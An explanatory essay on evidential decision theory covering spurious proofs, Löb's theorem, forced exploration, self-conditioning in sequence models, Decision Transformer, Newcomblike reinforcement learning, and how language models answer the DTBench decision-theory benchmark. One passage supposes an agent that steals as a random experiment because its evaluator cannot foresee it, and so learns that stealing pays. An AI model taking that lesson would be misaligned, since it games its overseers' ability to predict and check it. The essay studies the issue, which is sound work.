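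In Newcomb's problem, Eve will similarly take one box if she is certain she will take one, and both if she is certain she will take both. Her belief is true in each case. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the general point that beliefs this extreme can make an evidential agent do anything, whatever else she knows about the world.

People are rarely certain what they will do, but a program might be. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic program in a deterministic world. The program will take exactly one act, so if its credences describe the world accurately enough, they give every other act probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about what a program outputs on a given input. An agent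 that knows its own code and its input should therefore know what it will do before it has compared its options.

### Should she predict her own choice?

Some philosophers think that Eve's mistake was to have a credence about her own choice at all. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the agent's acts. These probabilities play no part in her choice, since she takes the act she likes best, however probable it was. We also can't measure them by offering her bets, as we might measure her credence that it will rain. If someone offers Eve a bet that she will take the $100, she can make sure of winning it, so her answer depends on how much she would gain and not on how probable she thought the act was.

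This principle rules out more than it seems to. The student in Schwarz's exam example has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If we also know that her credence in passing is 0.55, we can work out her credence that she will study:

P(study) = (0.55 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5

So if she can't have a credence that she will study, she can't have one that she will pass either. Spohn accepted this consequence, and he rejected Jeffrey's theory because it assigns probabilities to acts. He preferred a model from Peter Fishburn, which starts from the agent's credences in each outcome given each act (here 0.9 and 0.2) and doesn't derive them from anything else.

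Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks that a rational agent who has credences about her choice must be certain that she will choose rationally, and therefore that she won't take any option that is worse by her own standards. A rule of choice is supposed to rule out the worse options, but she has already excluded them as impossible, so the rule doesn't rule out anything more.

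Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that a rational person can doubt her own rationality. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which option is rational. And someone who is certain that she will order red wine can still order white. Hájek also thinks that a ban on credences about one's own choices would rule out too much. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any credence that she will worry would also be a credence that he will go to Iraq, so the ban would rule out both. For the same reason, a prisoner who is sure that her twin will choose as she does couldn't have any credence about what the twin will do.

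Hájek agrees with Joyce that a person who is deliberating has better evidence about her choice than anyone else, because she is aware of her own will. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* argues that this dispute is often about words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief", and that Joyce's view is close to his opponents' view.

Hájek rejects Spohn's ban, but he too would avoid dividing by zero by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Eve can then have a credence about what will happen if she takes the $100, even if she is certain that she won't. But the laws of probability barely constrain that credence. She could believe that taking the $100 would ruin her, and since she never takes it, she would never find out that she was wrong.

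*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a more relaxed view, on which it is always a fallacy to argue that you should do something because you are likely to do it. On this view, nobody needs to ban credences about acts to prevent it, because an act's probability doesn't enter into the calculation of its expected utility. This is true for the student, since studying is worth 0.1 and not studying −0.6 whether she thinks it 10% or 90% likely that she will study. But an agent's expectations about her choice can affect what she would infer from each act, and so indirectly affect the act's value.

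### Struck by a cosmic ray

The usual defence of EDT is that nobody is completely certain what she will do. A cosmic ray might strike Eve's brain and make her take the $100, for example. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a case in which this possibility makes things worse. A ray has a tiny chance of making Eve do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she will have to go to hospital for a $1,000 check-up.

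Suppose Eve is certain that, unless a ray strikes, she will take the $1. Taking the $100 now has a probability above zero, but only because of the rays. If she takes it, a ray must have struck her:

V(take $100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900

V(take $1) = 1

So under EDT she takes the $1, as she expected. On the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a ray has struck her and she loses $900, so she never sees evidence against her belief. But if she had started out certain that she would take the $100, taking it would have been worth $100 and taking the $1 would have been worth −$999, so she would have taken the $100, and that belief would have been confirmed too.

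Eve needs only a little doubt about her own decision to escape the trap. Suppose that a ray strikes one time in a million, and let q be her credence that she will decide to take the $100. Then:

P(ray | take $100) = 0.000001 × (1 − q) / (0.000001 × (1 − q) + 0.999999 × q)

If q is 1 in 10,000, this is about 1%, so taking the $100 is worth about $90 and she takes it. The $1 looks better only if q is below about nine in a million. An evidentialist can fairly say that no sensible person would be so sure of making such a silly choice. The case still shows that an agent needs to be unsure what she will decide. Eve's uncertainty about whether her brain would malfunction did not help.

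Under CDT, she should take the $100 whatever she expects to do, because taking it doesn't cause a cosmic ray to strike her. If you told a causal decision theorist that she only ever takes the $100 when a ray strikes her, she would take it anyway and prove you wrong. Soares and Fallenstein, who had used a similar case earlier, conclude that the underlying problem remains even when the probabilities are defined, because they can reflect what might make the agent take the act, which is irrelevant to what the act would achieve.

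Extreme beliefs can also lead an evidential agent to the right act. In the example of the letter about a scandal, an agent that assigns probability zero to paying will refuse to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's objection to this defense of EDT. If the theory gives good results only when someone else has found the best act and convinced the agent that it will take that act, the theory itself isn't identifying the best act.

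### Five dollars or ten

A program that uses logic instead of probabilities can fall into a similar trap. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. It knows its own code and the code of the world it is in. It spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

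Suppose an agent must choose between $5 and $10, and searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y. If it finds such a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain why the agent will always take the $5 if it searches for long enough, even though the $10 is worth more.

In formal logic, a sentence of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if 2 + 2 = 5, then I am a millionaire" is true whatever I earn. Let S be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing." Then we can reason as follows:

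1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent will find the proof and, because 5 is greater than 0, take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true. It won't take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true.

This doesn't yet show that S has a proof. But the agent's logical system can carry out the same reasoning, so it can prove the statement in step 4. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

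Löb showed that a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can prove P itself. This is surprising because one might expect a good system to be able to prove this for every sentence. His argument uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then P is true". Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can prove that L has a proof, and from L and this fact it can prove P. We are assuming that if P has a proof, P is true. So if L has a proof, P is true. This is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, P is true, and the system can prove P by repeating these steps.

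Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of S a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would get it nothing, and that claim is true only because the agent rejects the $10. The agent hasn't made a logical error, so thinking for longer won't help.

In the simplest version, it can help if the agent looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one that shows what each bill is worth. It will quickly prove that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it $10, so it will take the $10. But if we replace the world with one that works in the same way and is harder to analyse, the sensible proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the agent may find the spurious one first. Being only 95% sure that it faces this problem doesn't help the agent either, because it can reason the same way on the assumption that it does.

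This agent isn't following EDT, since it uses logical conditionals instead of conditional probabilities. Eve can't calculate the value of an act she is certain not to take, whereas this agent can prove that such an act would have any given value.

### Taking the other option on purpose

One remedy is forced exploration, in which the agent occasionally picks an option at random. Suppose Eve usually takes the $1 but takes the $100 at random one time in a thousand, and rays still strike one time in a million. When she takes the $100, the chance that a ray caused it is only about one in a thousand, so taking it is worth about $99. She will therefore start taking the $100 regularly.

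According to Demski and Garrabrant, exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. If Eve can tell that she isn't exploring this time, as far as she knows only a ray could make her take the $100, so she has the same problem as before. They suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its act takes a different one.

Researchers call a similar rule for agents that reason by proof "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent proves that it won't take an act, it immediately takes that act. This blocks the spurious proof. The agent knows that the $10 is worth $10, so if it could prove S, it could also prove that it won't take the $10. It would then take the $10, contrary to step 2. So the agent will find no proof of S, as long as it searches thoroughly for proofs about its own acts and its logical system proves only truths.

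The rule also limits what anyone can tell the agent. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent who pictures a number only just before choosing it, so that someone with her brain scans could demonstrate that she will choose 5. If he shows her the demonstration in time and she follows the rule, she will choose 10 and the demonstration will be wrong. Demski and Garrabrant make the same point about anyone who resolves to do the opposite of whatever a predictor tells her. No predictor can both be accurate and share its prediction with her.

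Forced exploration is dangerous because an agent that tries everything will sometimes do something terrible. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read her source code and wants to know whether she would steal. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think it worth punishing. She then learns that stealing benefits her, even though she wouldn't get the job if she stole as a matter of policy.

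Random experiments can also mislead an agent in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she normally takes both boxes, and the predictor knows her habits but can't foresee her experiments. Whenever she experiments by taking one box, she finds it empty. She will conclude that taking one box pays nothing, although she would find the million if she did it regularly. A causal decision theorist may be content with this result, but an evidentialist who wants to take one box can't get the probabilities she needs from such experiments.

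### Limits and oracles

Another remedy is to imagine the experiments without carrying them out. We give each act a small probability, calculate the probabilities conditional on it, and see what values they approach as that probability shrinks to zero. Game theorists do something similar with trembling-hand equilibrium, in which each player allows for a tiny chance that someone will choose an act by mistake.

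This solves the problem of the $5 and the $10. The probability that the agent gets $10 if it takes the $10 is 1, however small the chance that it takes it. That probability is therefore also 1 in the limit, and the agent can see that the $10 is worth more.

The method works less well when the agent could take the act by accident in more than one way. Suppose Eve is certain that she will decide on the $1, but she might take the $100 because of a harmless slip of the hand, with probability s, or because of a cosmic ray, with probability r. If the two never happen together, the chance that a ray is responsible is r/(r + s). Now let both probabilities shrink to zero:

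| | Chance that a ray is responsible, in the limit | Value of taking the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rays become rare much faster than slips | 0 | 100 |
| Rays and slips stay equally likely | 1/2 | −400 |
| Slips become rare much faster than rays | 1 | −900 |

Eve can get a definite answer for an act with probability zero, but the answer depends on which accidents she considers more likely. To get the sensible answer, she has to imagine taking the $100 without anything else having gone wrong. That is very close to imagining an intervention, which EDT was supposed to avoid.

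The researcher Jessica Taylor has worked on a version of this approach for programs, which get their conditional probabilities from an oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions no ordinary program could settle. The oracle is useful because an agent's credences about itself can affect what it does, so they have to remain correct after it has acted on them. Nobody can build such an oracle, so this version helps us study what an ideal evidential agent would do but doesn't tell us how to make one.

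### An unknown fact of mathematics

A program can also be uncertain about its own output, just as a person can be uncertain about the thousandth digit of pi. The answer is already fixed, but the program hasn't worked it out yet. Until it does, it can give some credence to each possible output and use Jeffrey's formula as usual.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some researchers hope to base an evidential version of FDT on this idea. The agent would condition on its decision function having a certain output, instead of intervening on that output. But the function has only one actual output, so any statement that it has a different one is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2017 that nobody had a formal definition of conditional probability that worked for such statements.

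Demski and Garrabrant add that an agent with limited knowledge of logic can still work out what it will do before it acts. It then has to divide by zero again when it weighs an act it knows it will not take, unless it deliberately avoids finding out what it will do.

Even an agent that remains uncertain may draw strange conclusions from the output it is considering. If you heard that a sensible person had picked up a $1 bill and left a $100 bill behind, you would assume she had a good reason. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a strange man nearby who is buying $1 bills for $1,000. If Eve reasoned this way about herself, the worse option would look better simply because choosing it would be so surprising. An evidentialist can reply that Eve can see there is no such man, and that she will take the $100 if she is sure each bill is worth its face value whatever she decides. That is true,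 but uncertainty about mathematics doesn't guarantee that her other credences will be so sensible.

People don't seem to have this difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant observe that someone who knows she is going to take $10 may have an absurd idea of what it would mean to take $5 instead, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse. A program can draw equally absurd conclusions about taking the $10, and these keep it from making the better choice. Its designer can easily see the mistake, because she can imagine replacing the program with one that takes the $10. The program can't compare its options in that way, because it is part of the world it is reasoning about.

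## What happens when a trained system treats its own actions as evidence?

A trained system that treats its own actions as evidence can become confident of facts it has no information about. This happens when it learned from someone who knew more than it does, so that each action in its training data was a sign of a fact hidden from the system. Systems that choose by assuming they will get a high reward make a related mistake, because they copy people who were merely lucky. Systems that learn the value of each action by trial and error can end up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Recent language models usually recommend taking only one box, but their answers are weak evidence about the rule their behaviour follows.

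### A prize or a frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) studies sequence models, which are trained to predict the next item in a series, as a language model predicts the next word. Such a model can also act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens it. The model learns from a record of which boxes she opened and what she found, but the record leaves out what she knew.

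The model predicts the expert well. Before she acts, it gives each box a probability of one half, and once she opens a box, it gives a probability of one that she will find the prize. But suppose the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, and picks one at random. In its record, whoever opened that box found the prize, so it again gives a probability of one to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had picked the other box, yet half the time it will find the frog.

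If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box the model opens, the two ways of updating give:

P(θ = a | a) = (1 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 1

P(θ = a | do(a)) = P(θ = a) = 0.5

The prize's location is a common cause of the expert's action and of what she finds. Ortega and colleagues correct for this by treating the model's own actions as interventions and conditioning only on what it observes. The model can then learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. Applying this correction requires causal knowledge, because if opening a box somehow put the prize inside, the record could look the same and the model would be right to be certain.

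The model isn't strictly following EDT, since it imitates an expert instead of choosing the act with the highest news value. An evidentialist can again object that the statistics came from a different kind of chooser. The objection seems correct, but learning only to continue the record doesn't teach a model to distinguish its own actions from the expert's.

### When losing looks like winning

The mistake can also make a system ignore bad results. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

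Suppose the model starts with a credence of 0.2 that arm 3 is the best, pulls it and wins nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, its new credence is:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out:

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

So a model that conditions on its own actions becomes more confident in an arm after losing on it. A second loss on that arm would raise its credence to one half.

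Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model settled on the best arm in one run and on a worse arm in the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and won only five of the twenty rounds. With interventions, it chose the best arm 14 times out of 15 in the last five rounds of the three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the difference.

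Language models can make the same mistake, because each word they produce becomes part of the text they use to predict the next one. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses there are cheeseburgers on the menu. A customer corrects it, and it agrees that there are tacos, but when she asks again it goes back to cheeseburgers. It has treated its own guess as though someone who knew the menu had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation clearly reveals the hidden fact, and large when the conversation is ambiguous and the model can't find out more.

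### Why recordings aren't enough

To learn the correction, the model has to practise making its own choices. At each step, it predicts what the expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done, and the training penalises the model if it gave her action a low probability. The model's own action stays in its history, but the model learns not to treat it as a clue to the hidden fact, because it chose the action without knowing that fact. Ortega and colleagues call this counterfactual teaching.

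The main drawback is that an expert has to be available throughout the model's practice. Suppose we have only recordings of drivers, and the model turns right where the recorded driver turned left. The recording can't show what would have happened after a right turn. We could switch to a recording of someone who turned right, but she may have been driving somewhere else, so her later actions may be wrong for this journey. Collecting more recordings doesn't help, even if they include every possible sequence of turns. The trainers need assumptions about what the drivers knew that the model doesn't. How to build these assumptions into training was an open problem in 2021, according to Ortega and colleagues.

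Conversation makes learning harder still, because either party might produce any given word. The model has to learn what each word means when the other party said it and when the model said it. If a conversation has three words, with two options for each, there are 8 possible histories if it doesn't matter who produced each word and 64 if it does.

### Copying the lucky

Some systems choose actions by conditioning on success. Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is trained on records of earlier agents' actions and the rewards that followed. The user specifies a high reward, and the system predicts what an agent who got that reward would have done.

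To see how this goes wrong, imagine a machine with two arms. The safe arm always pays $1. The risky arm pays $1 half the time and loses $4 the other half, so it loses $1.50 on average. The record contains 100 pulls of each:

| | Wins $1 | Loses $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe arm | 100 | 0 |
| Risky arm | 50 | 50 |

If you ask the system for $1, it looks at the 150 pulls that won $1. A third of these were pulls of the risky arm, so it pulls the risky arm a third of the time and averages about 17 cents, when it could have won $1 every time by pulling the safe arm. If earlier agents had pulled the risky arm 900 times and the safe arm 100 times, the system would choose the risky arm 82% of the time and lose about $1 on average. If the risky arm paid $2 when it won and you asked for $2, the system would never pull the safe arm.

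EDT doesn't make this mistake. It conditions on the act, so it values the safe arm at $1 and the risky arm at −$1.50. The system conditions on the outcome and infers which act went with it, so its answer depends on how often earlier agents chose each arm, which is irrelevant to which arm is better. Ortega and colleagues trace the problem to the same source as the prize-or-frog mistake. Choosing a target is an action and is no evidence about whether the system will be lucky, but conditioning on the target assumes that it will be.

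Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on three tasks that involve chance. The first was a gamble much like the one above, with one safe option and two risky ones. The second was a game of Connect Four against an opponent who, 20% of the time, won't play in the rightmost column. Some of the training games came from a player who always used that column, and who could win if the opponent failed to block it. The third was a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048. They compared a system conditioned on reward with Conservative Q-Learning, which estimates the value of each action, and with their own method, ESPER. The best possible average score was 1 on every task:

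| | Conditioned on reward | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four figure for the system conditioned on reward is doubtful because, according to the paper's text, this system averaged no more than 0.2. On 2048, the system did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them.

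ESPER removes luck from the target. It sorts the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict how the world will respond to an action. It then labels each record with the average reward of its group, and the user asks for a high average. In the two-armed example, the groups could be the two arms. Every risky pull, including the lucky ones, would get the label −$1.50, so a system asked for $1 would always choose the safe arm. Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a system of this kind can reliably reach a target only if reaching it reveals nothing extra about how chance events turned out. In practice, ESPER needs a good model of how the world responds, and its training can be sensitive to the settings.

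These experiments are old by machine learning standards, and the systems were small. But the argument about luck doesn't depend on size, because the two-armed calculation gives the same result however much data the system has.

### Learning when the world knows your policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system through rewards. In one common form, the learner estimates the value of each action from experience, usually takes the one with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked what such a learner ends up doing when its rewards depend on its policy as well as on its actions.

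An everyday example is a driverless car that decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so the car learns that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to its trips. But if all such cars become known for being careful, other drivers will start cutting them off, which the car's experiments couldn't have revealed.

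In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p that the learner will take one box, but can't foresee what it will do on a particular occasion. The average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Whatever its probability p of taking one box, the learner gets 5 more reward by taking both, so p falls towards zero and the learner's average reward falls to 5. If it always took one box, it would get an average of 10.

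Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. Here, that means every action the learner takes is the best available given that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A learner that stops experimenting early might keep taking one box, because it may never find out that taking both pays more.

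The learner reaches the causal answer without any concept of cause. It averages the rewards that followed each action, much as an evidentialist would, but the predictor can't foresee its experiments, so once its policy is fixed, its actions give no evidence about the forecast. In the usual version of the problem, the predictor forecasts the particular choice with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this version can be treated as an ordinary learning problem if the learner can't randomise unpredictably. One-boxing would then have the higher average reward, and the learner should learn to choose it. They also cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies come to favour the policy with the highest evidential expected utility.

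Some learners never settle on a policy. In one version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that always takes the action with the highest current estimate, apart from rare experiments, can't do that, so it keeps switching between cities. A learner that chooses actions more often the higher their estimated value can do better. In a variant where being caught in Aleppo is less bad, this kind of learner usually found the best mixture, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, as long as the randomness in its choices decreased slowly enough.

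But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which even this learner almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and whenever the learner gets close to it, its estimates push it away. They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the learner's probabilities, if a loss counts ten times as much as a win. Their simulations support this, but they haven't proved it.

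An agent's choices can also depend on who calculates its reward. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who estimates each act's expected utility. The agent uses one decision theory to seek a high score and the overseer uses another to calculate it. The situation determines which theory describes the agent's behaviour. An overseer who scores acts by their causal expected utility could therefore lead an agent that reasons evidentially to take both boxes.

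Researchers are still working on learning algorithms for such problems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that evidential and causal decision theory both fail to represent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem accurately. An evidentialist might reply that EDT was never meant to represent causal structure.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

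Language models learn from human writing, including writing about decision theory, so they can discuss these problems without ever having faced one. In December 2024, Oesterheld and others published a set of questions, now called DTBench, to test how well they do this. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench contains 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test whether a model can reason correctly about Newcomb-like problems, and a second expert checked every answer. Random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 ask about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and have no correct answers.

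*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a forum post from early 2026, summarises the main finding of the 2024 paper. Models that reasoned better about decision theory, and models more capable in general, were more likely to take one box. The more capable models may also have had different training data or methods, so this doesn't show that better reasoning leads to EDT.

Models have since become very good at the questions with correct answers. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. If a model like this gives an unusual answer to an attitude question, we can no longer assume that it misunderstood the problem.

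The attitude questions are harder to interpret. Cooper looked at those on which Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, didn't fully agree with EDT. Leaving aside questions with known flaws, she thought EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 and might differ on only a few. So a model that scores highly for EDT on this test may be just as close to FDT. One of the 13 had the structure of a smoking lesion problem. Both a follower of FDT and an evidentialist who uses the tickle defence would smoke in that problem, but Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking.

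Some of the flawed questions measure something other than the model's decision theory. In an example from *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer's AI assistant notices that her program will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which the test counts as the causal answer. But someone could prefer EDT and still think the assistant has no duty to warn her.

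In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every model chose one box when asked directly about Newcomb's problem, with web search turned off. None of them mentioned FDT. A commenter noticed that some of the models called the predictor "Omega", a name used on the forum LessWrong but not by most philosophers. The models may therefore have been repeating a view that is popular there.

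*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that seven newer models, asked for their "personal answers", all took one box too. Asked about the smoking lesion, one declined to answer and the others said they would smoke. That combination fits FDT, but it also fits an evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence for smoking but not for Newcomb's problem. The smoking question followed Newcomb's problem in the same conversation, so each model's earlier answers were part of the text it was continuing. Ortega and colleagues' work suggests that a model may then treat what it has already said as a guide to what it should say next.

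His most informative question replaced the million with $1,001. Two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was 99% accurate, which makes one box worth about $991 and both worth about $1,010. Grok got nearly the same figures but still took one box. On those figures, EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend taking both, so Grok's answer doesn't fit any of them. Claude also took one box, reasoning that it would get $1,001 instead of $1,000. That reasoning holds only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time.

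### From answers to behaviour

A model might recommend one box when asked about Newcomb's problem but ignore the evidence its own actions provide when it has to make a choice, so researchers have to watch models choose. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, by Cuhel, Za and Panos, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theory situations. Models had seemed to cooperate more when they recognised the other player as a copy of themselves. But they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they expected to match their own, so their cooperation depended on the expected match rather than the other player's identity.

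EDT recommends cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma, whereas a causal player who cared only about its own payoff would have no reason to cooperate. But FDT could also recommend cooperating if the other player reasons in the same way, and a model might have learned from human writing that people cooperate with those who think like them.

Varying the strength of the correlation would be a stricter test. If m is the probability that the two prisoners choose alike, then under the prison sentences used earlier, confessing brings an expected 5m years and staying silent brings 8 − 7m. An evidential player should therefore switch to silence when m rises above two-thirds, and this threshold should shift predictably if the sentences change. To separate EDT from FDT, the test would also need players whose choices match for some reason other than shared reasoning, such as the shared nationality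 in MacAskill's example, because only an evidential player should respond to that kind of match.
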